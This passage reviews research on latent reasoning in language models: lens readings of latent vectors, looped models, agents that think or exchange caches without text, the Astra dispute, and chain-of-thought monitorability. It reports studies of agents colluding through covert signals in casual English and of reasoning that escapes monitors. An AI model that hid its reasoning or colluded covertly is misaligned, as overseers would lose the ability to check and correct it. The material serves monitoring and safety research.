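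Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer model on a simplified version of the puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. It scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them. The vectors gave most weight to the correct next step but kept a significant share for the alternatives, a sign of parallel search that roughly matches the theory. A 12-layer model scored 61.6% with vectors and 63.0% without them, and its vectors no longer showed this sign. A deeper model apparently has enough layers to find a shortcut in one pass.

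Pretraining seems to be the other obstacle. When the researchers gave Qwen2-1.5B an equal mixture of several token embeddings, the last layers strongly favoured one continuation. A copy with random weights didn't do this, so the cause is what the model learned, not its architecture. They also tested Soft Thinking, which feeds an ordinary model a weighted mixture of tokens at each step. In QwQ-32B, these mixtures were already close to a single token, and replacing them with their most likely token barely changed the activations (the average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction).

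These vectors are easier to translate because each stands for one token rather than a sum of many. But this also removes the main theoretical advantage of vectors over text, at least in pretrained models trained by these methods.

The method used to read the vectors can also affect the result. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no questions that a model sometimes answered "yes" and sometimes "no". When they scored the two options in the normal answer format, one was already far ahead at the first vector. When they inserted the same vectors into a separate test prompt, both options kept substantial support until the last step. An auditor who used only the normal format would conclude that the answer was settled much earlier than the test prompt suggests.

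### Changing one vector at a time

Li and colleagues also set single vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3-4B. This changed 10–20% or more of the answers on GSM8K in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. Some positions, often in the middle, mattered much more than others. The stronger base models were less sensitive.

They then measured which later steps each change affected. In written reasoning, changing a step mainly affected the next one. In latent reasoning, the effect often bypassed the next step and reached a later one, and in Coconut it tended to go directly from an early vector to the last. Someone who assumes that each of the six vectors follows from the one before may therefore get the structure of the reasoning wrong, even if they read every vector correctly.

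Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the most optimistic account in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They call the vectors faithful, compressed versions of the written steps. They worked with larger models, up to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, and trained a linear map from a model's latent vectors to its activations at the ends of written steps. The mapped vectors were much closer in direction to those activations than the unmapped vectors were. But a map that returned the average activation for every problem might also pass that test. Unembedding the vectors directly gave the right token for the written step 38% of the time.

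The interventions suggest that the vectors only modestly influence the answer. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers. Transplanting the whole set from one problem into another changed 2.5%, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%.

Chang and colleagues also used their findings to steer the models without retraining. Moving a vector towards the mapped version of a written step raised the Qwen3-8B Coconut model's accuracy on GSM8K from 50.4% to 51.9%, or about 20 more correct answers out of 1,319. They tried five kinds of edit on three models and three sets of maths problems, and accuracy rose every time, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be all noise. But by their description, one of the edits pushes a vector in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely, which requires already knowing the answer.

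### Reading a loop

Looped models are a different problem because the vector that goes round the loop may be far from the output. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) applied the J-lens to Ouro-2.6B, which has four loops, and to Huginn, which they ran for 16 loops.

Wang and Reid found readable content in Ouro's early loops by building a separate lens for each loop, aimed at the end of that loop. For "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop gave words such as "boots" and "footwear", and the second gave "Italy", which isn't in the prompt. A lens aimed at the final output, as in an ordinary model, had given only punctuation in the first three loops, so Ouro had seemed to do nothing readable until its last loop.

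Ouro's training explains why the first lens failed. It scores the model's prediction after every loop, so each loop ends in a vector the unembedding can decode directly. The next loop converts that vector back into its own internal form, and an average of slopes can't capture this conversion. This also makes correction harder because each loop tends to rebuild the original concept, so an intervention has to be repeated in every remaining loop to have a lasting effect.

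For Huginn, the lens works over about two loops. When Wang and Reid asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third loop and stayed readable until the sixteenth. It stayed readable because Huginn receives the question again on every loop, not because the model stores the answer. When the researchers swapped in a different question partway through, the final answer changed to match in all 30 tests, even when only the last few loops remained. The vector by itself keeps very little for more than about two loops.

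The readings can also help explain mistakes. Another version of the riddle asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Huginn wrongly answered "euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its readings. Ouro correctly answered "lira". Its readings for "Italy" grew stronger from loop to loop, while those for "euro" peaked in the second loop and then declined.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared each layer's output as the loops ran with its output after 128 loops, on 256 GSM8K problems. In Huginn, a smaller looped model called Parcae and a Llama model converted to loops, each layer soon settled on its own nearly fixed vector. The block then repeated the same cycle, and its attention patterns stopped changing. The layers of Ouro-1.4B never settled in this way. Tests on untrained networks suggest that receiving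 the question again on every loop is important for keeping a loop stable.

A model that has settled is easier to read, because one cycle represents all the later ones. Wang and Reid found that lenses fitted to different loops of Huginn were almost identical. Settling also suggests that a model's opaque serial depth can greatly overstate how much hidden reasoning it does, since running a settled loop another hundred times wouldn't add a hundred steps of reasoning.

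Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, found further signs that many loops do little. They applied each model's own output layers after every loop. In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of answer tokens were already final after the first loop. In LoopUS, a Qwen model converted to loops, only a third were final after one loop, but 96% were final after two. Huginn was the only model whose answers settled gradually, with a third of its tokens final after one loop and 90% after 8 to 11. Tristan von Busch read Huginn with two versions of the logit lens and likewise saw answers change from wrong to right as the loops went on.

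A model can revise an answer without working through steps, though. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* also applied two lenses to Huginn and found that their readings disagreed from layer to layer and gave little evidence of a readable chain of reasoning.

The findings also conflict on whether harder problems take more loops. Wang and Reid found that answers to harder prompts became readable later, but they used only a few prompts. In a much larger test, Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no difference between the easiest and hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. But the models in that test were writing out their solutions, so they might have handled the extra difficulty by writing more text instead of using more loops. On plain arithmetic, Huginn's answer changed between loops more often as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

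### Training a model to explain the vectors

Another option is to train a verbalizer on latent vectors instead of using a lens, but nobody knows the right descriptions to train it on. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* describe an informal attempt with a CODI version of Llama 3.2-1B. The verbalizer learned to predict the final answer, the effect of removing a step, and the question that produced a given set of vectors. Its descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it output "72", the answer to the problem. The author thinks the verbalizer learned to do little besides find the final answer because all the training tasks involved it.

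The alternative is to make readability part of the model's training. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5-VL, an image and text model. The model receives its own latent vectors as input, with a request to decode them, and learns to put them into words. This gives the vectors a training signal they would otherwise lack. But a model that can explain its vectors well may still use them differently when it answers.

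*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* presents a method with a decoder that turns the vectors into written steps. On about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order. The researchers then changed one number in a question so that an intermediate result changed too. The decoded steps usually contained the new result, and the model's answer agreed with the steps far more often than it did under the comparison methods. A record that is complete on only about half of the questions would still be a poor basis for supervision, but testing whether the decoded steps change with the question is more informative than judging the quality of the explanations.

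### Whether the vectors would stay readable

Nearly all the encouraging results come from models that learned from written solutions, so we should expect their vectors to have something in common with that text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say that their results may be an artefact of this training, and that unembedding might not work on models that learn latent reasoning in some other way.

*CALR* (2026) shows that a model can need its latent vectors even when they contain no reasoning that a person could read. It examines models that learn their latent steps from images of written reasoning. The version with continuous vectors needed them to answer, but vectors from one problem worked just as well in another, so they acted as a general signal and contained nothing specific to the problem. Decoding them recovered no chain of thought. In a version with discrete codes, replacing or deleting the codes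 hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 0.51 and 0.53.

Huginn shows that worked solutions are not the only source of readability. It was trained to predict ordinary text and never had to match its loops to the steps of a solution, yet Wang and Reid could read unspoken concepts in it. However, Huginn still has to turn its vectors into words at the end. Wang and Reid also suggest that training it with a varying number of loops keeps all its vectors somewhat close to words, because the output layers have to work with vectors from many different depths. A developer who fixed the number of loops and scored only the last one would remove this pressure to stay close to words.

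The limited evidence on how model size affects readability is mixed. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe went from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2-1B, the share of answers with a recoverable chain changed by at most 8 percentage points for CODI but fell by as much as 49 for Coconut. This may be because CODI ties the larger model's activations directly to those of a teacher, while Coconut only requires the vectors to help predict the remaining text. If so, readability at larger sizes will depend a lot on the training method.

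Longer reasoning may make the vectors harder to read than larger models do. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work on CODI in which the intermediate results were readable for problems with fewer than three steps, but the middle ones disappeared in longer problems. Arithmetic is also the easiest case for a lens, since small numbers often have their own tokens. Even there, the vectors rarely contained signs such as plus or minus, so the researchers had to infer the operation from the numbers around it. That would be much harder with an argument about a software fault, where each step is a claim and there may be no agreed solution to compare it with.

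The most useful model to read next might be the one Fan and colleagues trained only on final answers. If its intermediate results were as readable as CODI's, that would be good evidence that readability doesn't depend on copying written steps.

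## Agents that think or communicate without text between steps

Most latent reasoning models answer one question and stop. An agent also has to call tools, keep track of its work, exchange messages and report to people. Today agents use text for all of these tasks and for their private thinking, but only some of these uses require it.

An agent that does all its thinking in vectors still needs text for tool calls and reports to people. Text is only a convenience for its private thinking, because the task can succeed without anyone reading it.

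A model working on a single task can keep its attention cache as memory instead of writing notes. But only the weights that produced a cache can use it directly, so text is safer for notes that must survive a change of model or that a person may want to check. Similarly, agents that are copies of one model can send each other caches as messages, but agents running different models need a trained translator.

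### A model that switches between vectors and text

Zou and colleagues built HybridAgent from Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and gave it a Python interpreter and a live search engine. It does its private thinking without text but still uses text with these tools.

In text mode it works like any language model. To start latent mode, it writes a special marker. From then on, a small network called HybridLink turns each final-layer vector into the next input:

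$$e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The added term makes the vector look more like the embeddings the first layer normally receives. Without it, the 14B model scored 71.4% on MATH500 instead of 88.2%. Latent mode ends when the closest token embedding to the vector is that of a closing marker, within limits of 16 and 256 steps per stretch.

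The agent can then write a tool call. Its cache keeps the text, the latent vectors and the tool's output, so the agent continues from all three on the next turn without having to put the vectors into words.

### Two stages of training

In the first, supervised stage, Zou and colleagues took 54,000 worked examples from text agents and marked some steps as latent. They used language models to identify which steps an auditor would need to see, and also considered the model's own uncertainty, so routine steps with low uncertainty became latent. Tool calls and key decisions stayed as text. Another model, given only the visible parts, then restored any step whose absence made the agent's decisions hard to follow.

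HybridLink learned to turn the vector at each latent position into the embedding of the word at that position in the original example. At first the model always received the correct words as input, but in use it receives HybridLink's predictions, which can be wrong. The last part of this stage therefore ran every example twice, replacing the correct embeddings on the second pass with HybridLink's predictions from the first. This raised the 14B model's score on MATH500 from 73.8% to 84.2%, about the same as with ordinary training on text (83.8%).

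The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, which needs a probability for each sampled token, and latent vectors have none. But the agent still samples its text at random, and the vectors follow with certainty from whatever came before them. The probability of a whole attempt $\tau$ at question $x$ is therefore the product over its text tokens alone,

$$\pi(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \pi(y_t \mid x, \tau_{<t}),$$

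where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of positions where the agent sampled text. During each update, the software replays the recorded vectors unchanged, so no error signal has to travel back through a long chain of them. The price is that the reward never directly indicates how a vector should have been different.

The reward is based on correct answers, valid format and the use of both tools. It does not favour either mode, but the 14B agent did more of its work in latent mode as training went on.

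### What the benchmarks and cost figures support

Zou and colleagues tested the agent on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and web research. The 8B version's lead over text agents was largest on tasks that need tools. On GAIA, a set of practical research questions, it scored 43.7%, against 38.8% for the best text agent of the same size. On WebWalker, which requires searching through websites, it scored 42.5% against 32.0%. Coconut, on the same base model, scored 3.9% on GAIA and 0.5% on WebWalker. On mathematics, the lead over text was about two points, which is within the margin of error.

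The switch from text may not explain the whole advantage. When Zou and colleagues removed the reward for using both tools, the 8B agent's GAIA score fell to 38.8%, so that reward mattered as much as the switch.

The headline speed-up is 1.8 to 2.6 times, and the main comparison with text agents gives 2.1. A latent step still takes a full pass through the model, so nearly all of the speed-up has to come from taking fewer steps. For Qwen3-4B, Zou and colleagues also estimate that answering a million questions would cost \$98 instead of \$359, a 3.7-fold reduction. The estimate assumes a price for GPU time and leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and running the tools. The reduction is also larger than their step counts imply. The 4B agent took about 35% fewer steps than the text agent, which should cut the cost by a factor of about 1.5. The cost figure presumably comes from a different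 mix of questions, on which the text agent wrote much more.

### Reading the latent steps

To show people what happened in latent mode, the software prints the token whose embedding is closest in direction to each vector. The decoded text is rough but readable. In one example, the agent had to name the field of the physicist who discovered Wien's displacement law. The law appeared as "William's distance law" in one part of the decoded text, but both its name and Wilhelm Wien's were correct in another, and the agent reached the right answer.

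Interventions show that the agent uses these vectors. Replacing them with vectors from another problem lowered the 14B agent's accuracy on MATH500 from 88.2% to 48.6%. Replacing each vector with the embedding of its nearest token lowered it only to 87.2%, and lowered the 8B agent's accuracy from 84.6% to 82.6%. The second replacement is an unusually direct test of coverage because it measures how much accuracy the agents lose when the printed words replace the vectors, which is one or two points on these problems.

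This is because the vectors were trained to imitate the words of written solutions. HybridAgent's reasoning is therefore close to ordinary text that isn't written out. That makes it easier to supervise, but HybridAgent is weak evidence that agents can benefit from thoughts that words can't express. The test would also miss any content that doesn't affect the answers to maths problems.

Zou and colleagues also tested how well a weak monitoring model could predict, from the visible text alone, whether an agent's answers to the 500 problems in MATH500 were right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.860 with the 14B HybridAgent and 0.818 with a text agent that showed all its reasoning, so hiding the routine steps did not make its predictions worse. But the test covered only honest mistakes in mathematics, and nobody tested an agent with something to conceal.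 The visible steps were informative because people designed the training examples that way, and reinforcement learning does not reward the agent for keeping them informative.

### One task with and without written thoughts

One GAIA question asks how many cups of honey someone must remove from a gallon before the rest weighs less than a gallon of mayonnaise. The agent has to use densities from a particular chemistry textbook. The table compares HybridAgent's published run with a text agent that takes the same steps and writes everything down.

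| Stage | Text agent: visible | HybridAgent: visible | HybridAgent: latent, after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The whole plan | The goal, and the decision to look up densities | The need to compare only the contents, using the textbook's densities |
| Search | Query and results | Query and results | Nothing |
| Choice of densities | 1.42 and 0.91 g/mL, perhaps with a reason | 1.42 and 0.91 g/mL | No reason |
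| Arithmetic | Every conversion and sum | The two starting masses, the mass of a cup, and a result of more than 5.75 cups | The conversions and the inequality |
| Check | Python code and output | Python code and output | Nothing |
| Answer | 6 | 6 | Six cups are necessary and sufficient |

An observer who saw only HybridAgent's text could check the arithmetic almost as well as one who saw the full version. The choice of densities is harder to check. The first search result gave both substances a density of about 5 g/mL, and at that density removing one cup would be enough. The agent ignored that figure, and the reason appears in neither its text nor its decoded vectors. A text agent might have left out the reason too. If an agent used Coconut's kind of feedback, the observer would have the tool calls, the results, the answer and whatever a lens could recover.

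Even if latent steps can be read, it matters who can read them. Zou and colleagues suggest that only the company running the agent could decode them, and present this as protection against competitors who copy reasoning. A customer or outside auditor would then see only the middle column.

### Passing caches between copies of one model

LatentMAS, an earlier system with the same lead researcher, removes the text between agents. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) set up four copies of one model as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Only the solver writes text. Each of the other three feeds vectors back into itself for up to 80 steps, using a fixed matrix to adapt them and no extra training. It then passes its cache from every layer to the next agent, which continues as if it had processed that material itself.

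Across nine benchmarks, this arrangement was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same four agents exchanging text, and about four times as fast. Some of the gains are tiny. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-14B scored 66.7% with caches and 63.3% with text, a difference of one problem in 30. The cache is also large. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes it as the main thing such agents now have to transmit and proposes compressing it.

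A higher score doesn't show that the agents communicated. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested for communication by giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question, which should lower accuracy if the cache's contents matter.

In one test, only the sender had the facts, which were four made-up pairs of words, and the receiver had to pick the right partner for one of them. With the correct cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache of irrelevant pairs, its accuracy fell to 23–25%, which is what guessing would give.

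On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could see the whole question, giving it the correct cache instead of another question's cache made almost no difference. For Qwen3 models on school maths, science and medical questions, Cheng and colleagues found that the advantage was at most 2.8 points, the gain LatentMAS had reported. On the medical questions, a cache full of zeros lowered scores by 14.7 points, but another question's cache lowered them by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needs a normal-looking cache on those questions, regardless of which question the cache came from.

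Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran a similar audit and got less uniform results. On MATH-500, LatentMAS's messages raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points. Messages from a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the right content added the other 6.7. On GSM8K, the right content helped the 4B model but seemed to hurt the 8B one, though those samples had only 100 and 60 questions. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions in each of five runs, so their finding is more reliable for easy problems. On harder problems, the agents may have more useful information to share.

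### Why different models need a translator

A model's attention matrices produce the vectors in its cache. A separately trained model has different matrices, so the same concept lies along a different direction. It may also have a different number of layers and split the text into different tokens. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) compared caches from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and found them far apart, even though the models belong to one family. A small trained network could move the first model's caches into the region that the second one uses.

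Their system, C2C, pairs up the layers of the two models, starting from the last. For each layer $n$ of the receiver, a trained network $F_n$ combines the receiver's cache $C_n$ with the matching cache $C^S_{m(n)}$ from the sender and adds the result:

$$C_n^{\text{new}} = C_n + F_n\big(C_n,\, C^S_{m(n)}\big).$$

A learned switch turns this off at layers where it doesn't help. Both language models stay fixed, and only the translator trains.

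Qwen3-0.6B scored 42.9% on a general knowledge test when its cache was fused with Qwen2.5-0.5B's, 41.0% when Qwen2.5-0.5B sent it a text message instead, and 35.5% without help. Writing the message took 1.3 seconds, and fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds. But Qwen3-0.6B still scored 42.2% in a control where the sender was another copy of itself, which had no new knowledge to add. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the trained network and the extra processing, and only a little from the other model's knowledge.

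Cheng and colleagues' private-facts test detected no transfer of specific content through C2C. The test is somewhat unfair to C2C, which requires both models to read the same input. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a translator without that requirement.

*XBridge* (2026) reports that translated vectors preserve the general context but tend to lose names, numbers and rare words, so it adds a separate channel of discrete symbols for them. Learned messages also may not carry over to new tasks. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), adapters trained for one task gave no detectable benefit on others. Text has neither limitation, so agents built on different models have a good practical reason to keep using it.

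### Reading interacting agents with the J-lens

People may not be able to follow what agents tell each other, even when the agents communicate in text. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) studied agents that secretly work together while writing in ordinary English. All the agents were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters, so the same J-lens could be used on all of them.

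In one task, a player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual remarks. The J-lens found words for the correct range (negative, neutral or hot) in the partner's activations in 41–62% of hands, depending on the range. When the same player had honest instructions, it found them in at most 10% of hands.

The researchers then swapped "hot" and "negative" in the partner's activations, everywhere except at the position that produces the answer. Before the swap, the partner misread 2% of negative hands as hot. After a slightly strengthened swap, it misread 57%. Swapping random pairs of words had no such effect. The design is sound, though it covers only 61 negative hands. It supports the conclusion that the partner decodes the signal partly through directions that people can read, and in this case the vectors were easier to interpret than the English.

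The evidence about intentions is weaker. In a set of workplace scenarios, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readings just before they replied, compared with 33 when the same agents were given honest instructions. But Molinari and Bettineschi built the word lists from words that were unusually common in the colluders' readings, which probably exaggerates the gap. The colluders' private instructions also told them to work against the task, so the words may reflect those instructions rather than an intention.

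Molinari and Bettineschi also built a detector that looks for concepts two agents share with each other more than with the rest of the group. It needs no labelled examples of collusion. Across four models, it scored 0.921 on the workplace scenarios (a score of 0.5 is guessing). It scored 0.519 when the agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, and the detector saw each agent only once. Honest agents with related roles also share concepts, and in practice agents often have different roles. The method requires every agent to run on the same model, and nobody has yet tried it on agents that exchange caches instead of text.

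## What deployed models do without writing, and how far their writing can be trusted

Coconut, Ouro and HybridAgent come from research groups and have at most 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models are far larger, and their makers keep the weights private, so outsiders can't inspect the vectors. But anyone can ask a commercial model to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and test how hard a question it can still answer correctly. Researchers can also test how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from what it writes.

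### The dispute over Astra

The technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Citing a person with knowledge of the model's development, it reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means it runs some of its layers more than once before each token. It said this had improved the model's performance but meant that less of its thinking would appear in writing.

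Hashim quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, responded with a string of expletives. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several experts, apparently including Kokotajlo, worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A developer can also raise the number of loops later without storing more weights, so a cautious setting today may not last.

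Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one pass, so later models learned to write out long reasoning. If Astra is at most twice as deep, it must still write to get through a long problem. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He also didn't specify whether his figure covers one token or a whole response, which matters if the loops share a cache. He said he expected written reasoning to become harder to monitor, for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

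Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several companies and institutes that calls written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), Constantin points out that the paper recommended that developers measure and report the very things people now wanted to know about Astra. Developers file such a report with the AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

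Raschka thought the alarm was overblown. He argued that repeating layers is much like adding them, and that a model that does this can still write out its reasoning. Making more passes may reduce the number of written steps a model needs, but so may making the model bigger, and he said nobody raised an alarm when OpenAI scaled up from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol. He is right that the two cases are alike, but that only reassures people who weren't worried about bigger models. Loops also make extra depth need less storage.

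### One question at four lengths

Rohan Subramani tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions. He told the models to give the answer as their first token, without showing any working. Across 540 attempts by each model, OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens.

One of his questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor. The easiest version of the question names the capital. Harder versions make the model work out the capital from a river, the river from a city on it, and the city from a famous scientist born there.

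| What the question names | Steps to the answer | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts by each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The city on the river | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The scientist | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

These are repeated attempts at one question, so they don't show how often Astra would answer six-step questions in general. The difference between 70% and 62% could also be chance. The fall from 62% to 20% is more informative, because the extra fact is a scientist's birthplace that any large language model can recall. Astra probably failed because it had no layers left to use the fact.

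Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. On a question about a physicist whose first name starts like the name of a grain, Astra was right every time, even when the prompt identified the grain only through a country's flag and its national drink. Sol was right 5% of the time on that version and never on a shorter one. Neither model ever decoded a cipher from a single example. In Subramani's summary, Astra can manage four or five steps when at least one of them needs a fairly rare fact, and Sol can manage two or three.

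### How long a task fits into an immediate answer

Other researchers express the limit as a time. They estimate how long a person would need for each question and fit a curve to the model's success rate when it answers without writing:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \log t + b)}},$$

where $t$ is the human time and $a$ is negative, because success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p$ is 0.5.

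*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies this method to 31 benchmarks with short answers. An earlier study estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3 minutes. Astra answered so many questions correctly that there is little evidence of where it starts to fail, and the estimate changes a great deal depending on how the analysis treats the benchmarks Astra has mastered.

| Treatment of the benchmarks | Astra's time horizon |
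|---|---|
| Use all 31 as they are | 150 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra scores zero on them | 19 minutes |
| Leave out the benchmarks Astra has mastered | 9 minutes |

The researchers settled on a horizon of 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Their assumption about the imaginary benchmarks is sensible, since a model that solves only 31% of the sudokus in the set is unlikely to do a day's work without writing anything. But the number of imaginary benchmarks is subjective. With three of them, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the median estimate is 43 minutes and the interval is 10 minutes to 5 hours. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the horizon shrinks to about a minute and a half.

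The raw scores need no such assumptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without written reasoning on some of the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract reasoning) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
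| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |

Astra had a different instruction, which told it to answer from immediate recall. This could explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%. Astra gained little on Sudoku and crosswords, which force a solver to try out entries that depend on one another.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar jump in mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without written working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

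The 40-minute figure measures how long a task takes people, not how long a model plans privately. Much of what makes a maths problem slow for a person is calculation that a model can do in parallel or has practised so often that it takes only a few layers. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any of the multi-hop questions Astra struggles with in under two minutes. These questions about rivers and airports involve very little work, but each step depends on the one before.

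In one follow-up experiment, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt, and Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The numbers can't contain any of the model's reasoning, because the researchers wrote them, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. Some of the benefit of a long chain of thought might therefore have nothing to do with what the words mean.

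### Contamination, scale or looping

A model can look good at silent reasoning because it saw the questions in training. Subramani suspected this because a half-hour horizon seemed hard to reconcile with Pachocki's statement about depth. He dropped the idea after Astra did well on questions he had just made up. Such contamination may still inflate scores on older public benchmarks.

Another experiment used randomly generated problems that no training set could contain. Each was a list of small calculations on four variables, such as `b = b - d` followed by `d = a + 1`, and the model had to give the final value of one variable straight away. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to 50%. But Astra could sometimes guess the result of a long, simple list without doing every step, because multiplication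 and division make some results much more likely than others. The experimenter wrote new versions that removed this shortcut, one using only swaps and another using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. Swaps can be combined in parallel, as with the three cups, so the version with addition is probably the better test of serial calculation. All the models did worse on the new versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

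These results make contamination a poor explanation for the whole jump. They also limit how much of it we can attribute to factual knowledge. Bigger models store more rare facts, and a model that hasn't learned an airport's name will fail Subramani's question no matter how many layers it has, but keeping track of four variables doesn't require any facts.

Additional depth could explain Astra's estimated time horizon. In experiments on open-weight models, the time horizon doubled each time the number of layers grew by a factor of 1.3, though the researchers warned that the models also differed in several other ways. Doubling the depth takes about 2.6 such steps, so it would make the horizon about six times as long. Six times GPT-5.5's 3 minutes is 18 minutes, which is within the range estimated for Astra. Pachocki's statement is therefore compatible with the test results if Astra is about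 twice as deep as its predecessor, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Repeating the same layers should also add somewhat less to the horizon than new layers would.

Subramani suspects that loops do more than add depth. Suppose a model identifies the capital at layer 60, but its MLPs store the name of the airport at layer 30. In an ordinary transformer, the vector has already passed layer 30, so the model fails unless it has stored the fact again after layer 60. A looped model runs layer 30 again and can retrieve the name then. It also takes its whole vector back to the start, whereas a model that writes takes back one token. This explanation fits the multi-hop results well. But in most of the small looped models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the answer hardly changed after the first loop, so a model with loops may not use them this way.

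According to Subramani, OpenAI says the cause is Astra's greater intelligence, not recurrence or training against the chain of thought. He objects that this "doesn't feel like an explanation at all", because something in the model has to carry out the extra steps, and a more intelligent model could just as well do them in writing. His objection is fair, but the tests can't show which mechanism was responsible. Finding out would require a copy of Astra with the same data and the same amount of computation but no loops, which only OpenAI could train.

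### What makes unwritten reasoning stronger

A more general OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., November 2026), examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote. Pachocki and colleagues measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. A model needs the first ability to do something without writing about it, and the second to keep it out of what it does write. Pachocki and colleagues call both imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so.

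They found that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims to lower this number, and that could strengthen silent reasoning because textbooks and web pages often give the result of a calculation without its steps. To predict the result, a model has to work it out before the next token, and training rewards it when it does.

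draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together, and wants every leading company to publish how they are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation like this can't show what causes the improvement. Larger models, more data and better architectures all lower perplexity, and any of them might add to silent reasoning by a separate route. It does suggest that a company can't avoid the problem just by avoiding loops.

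Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning in OpenAI's study. So Pachocki's original statement and the critics' worry are both partly right. Monitoring gets harder as models improve, even if their design stays the same, and some designs make it harder still.

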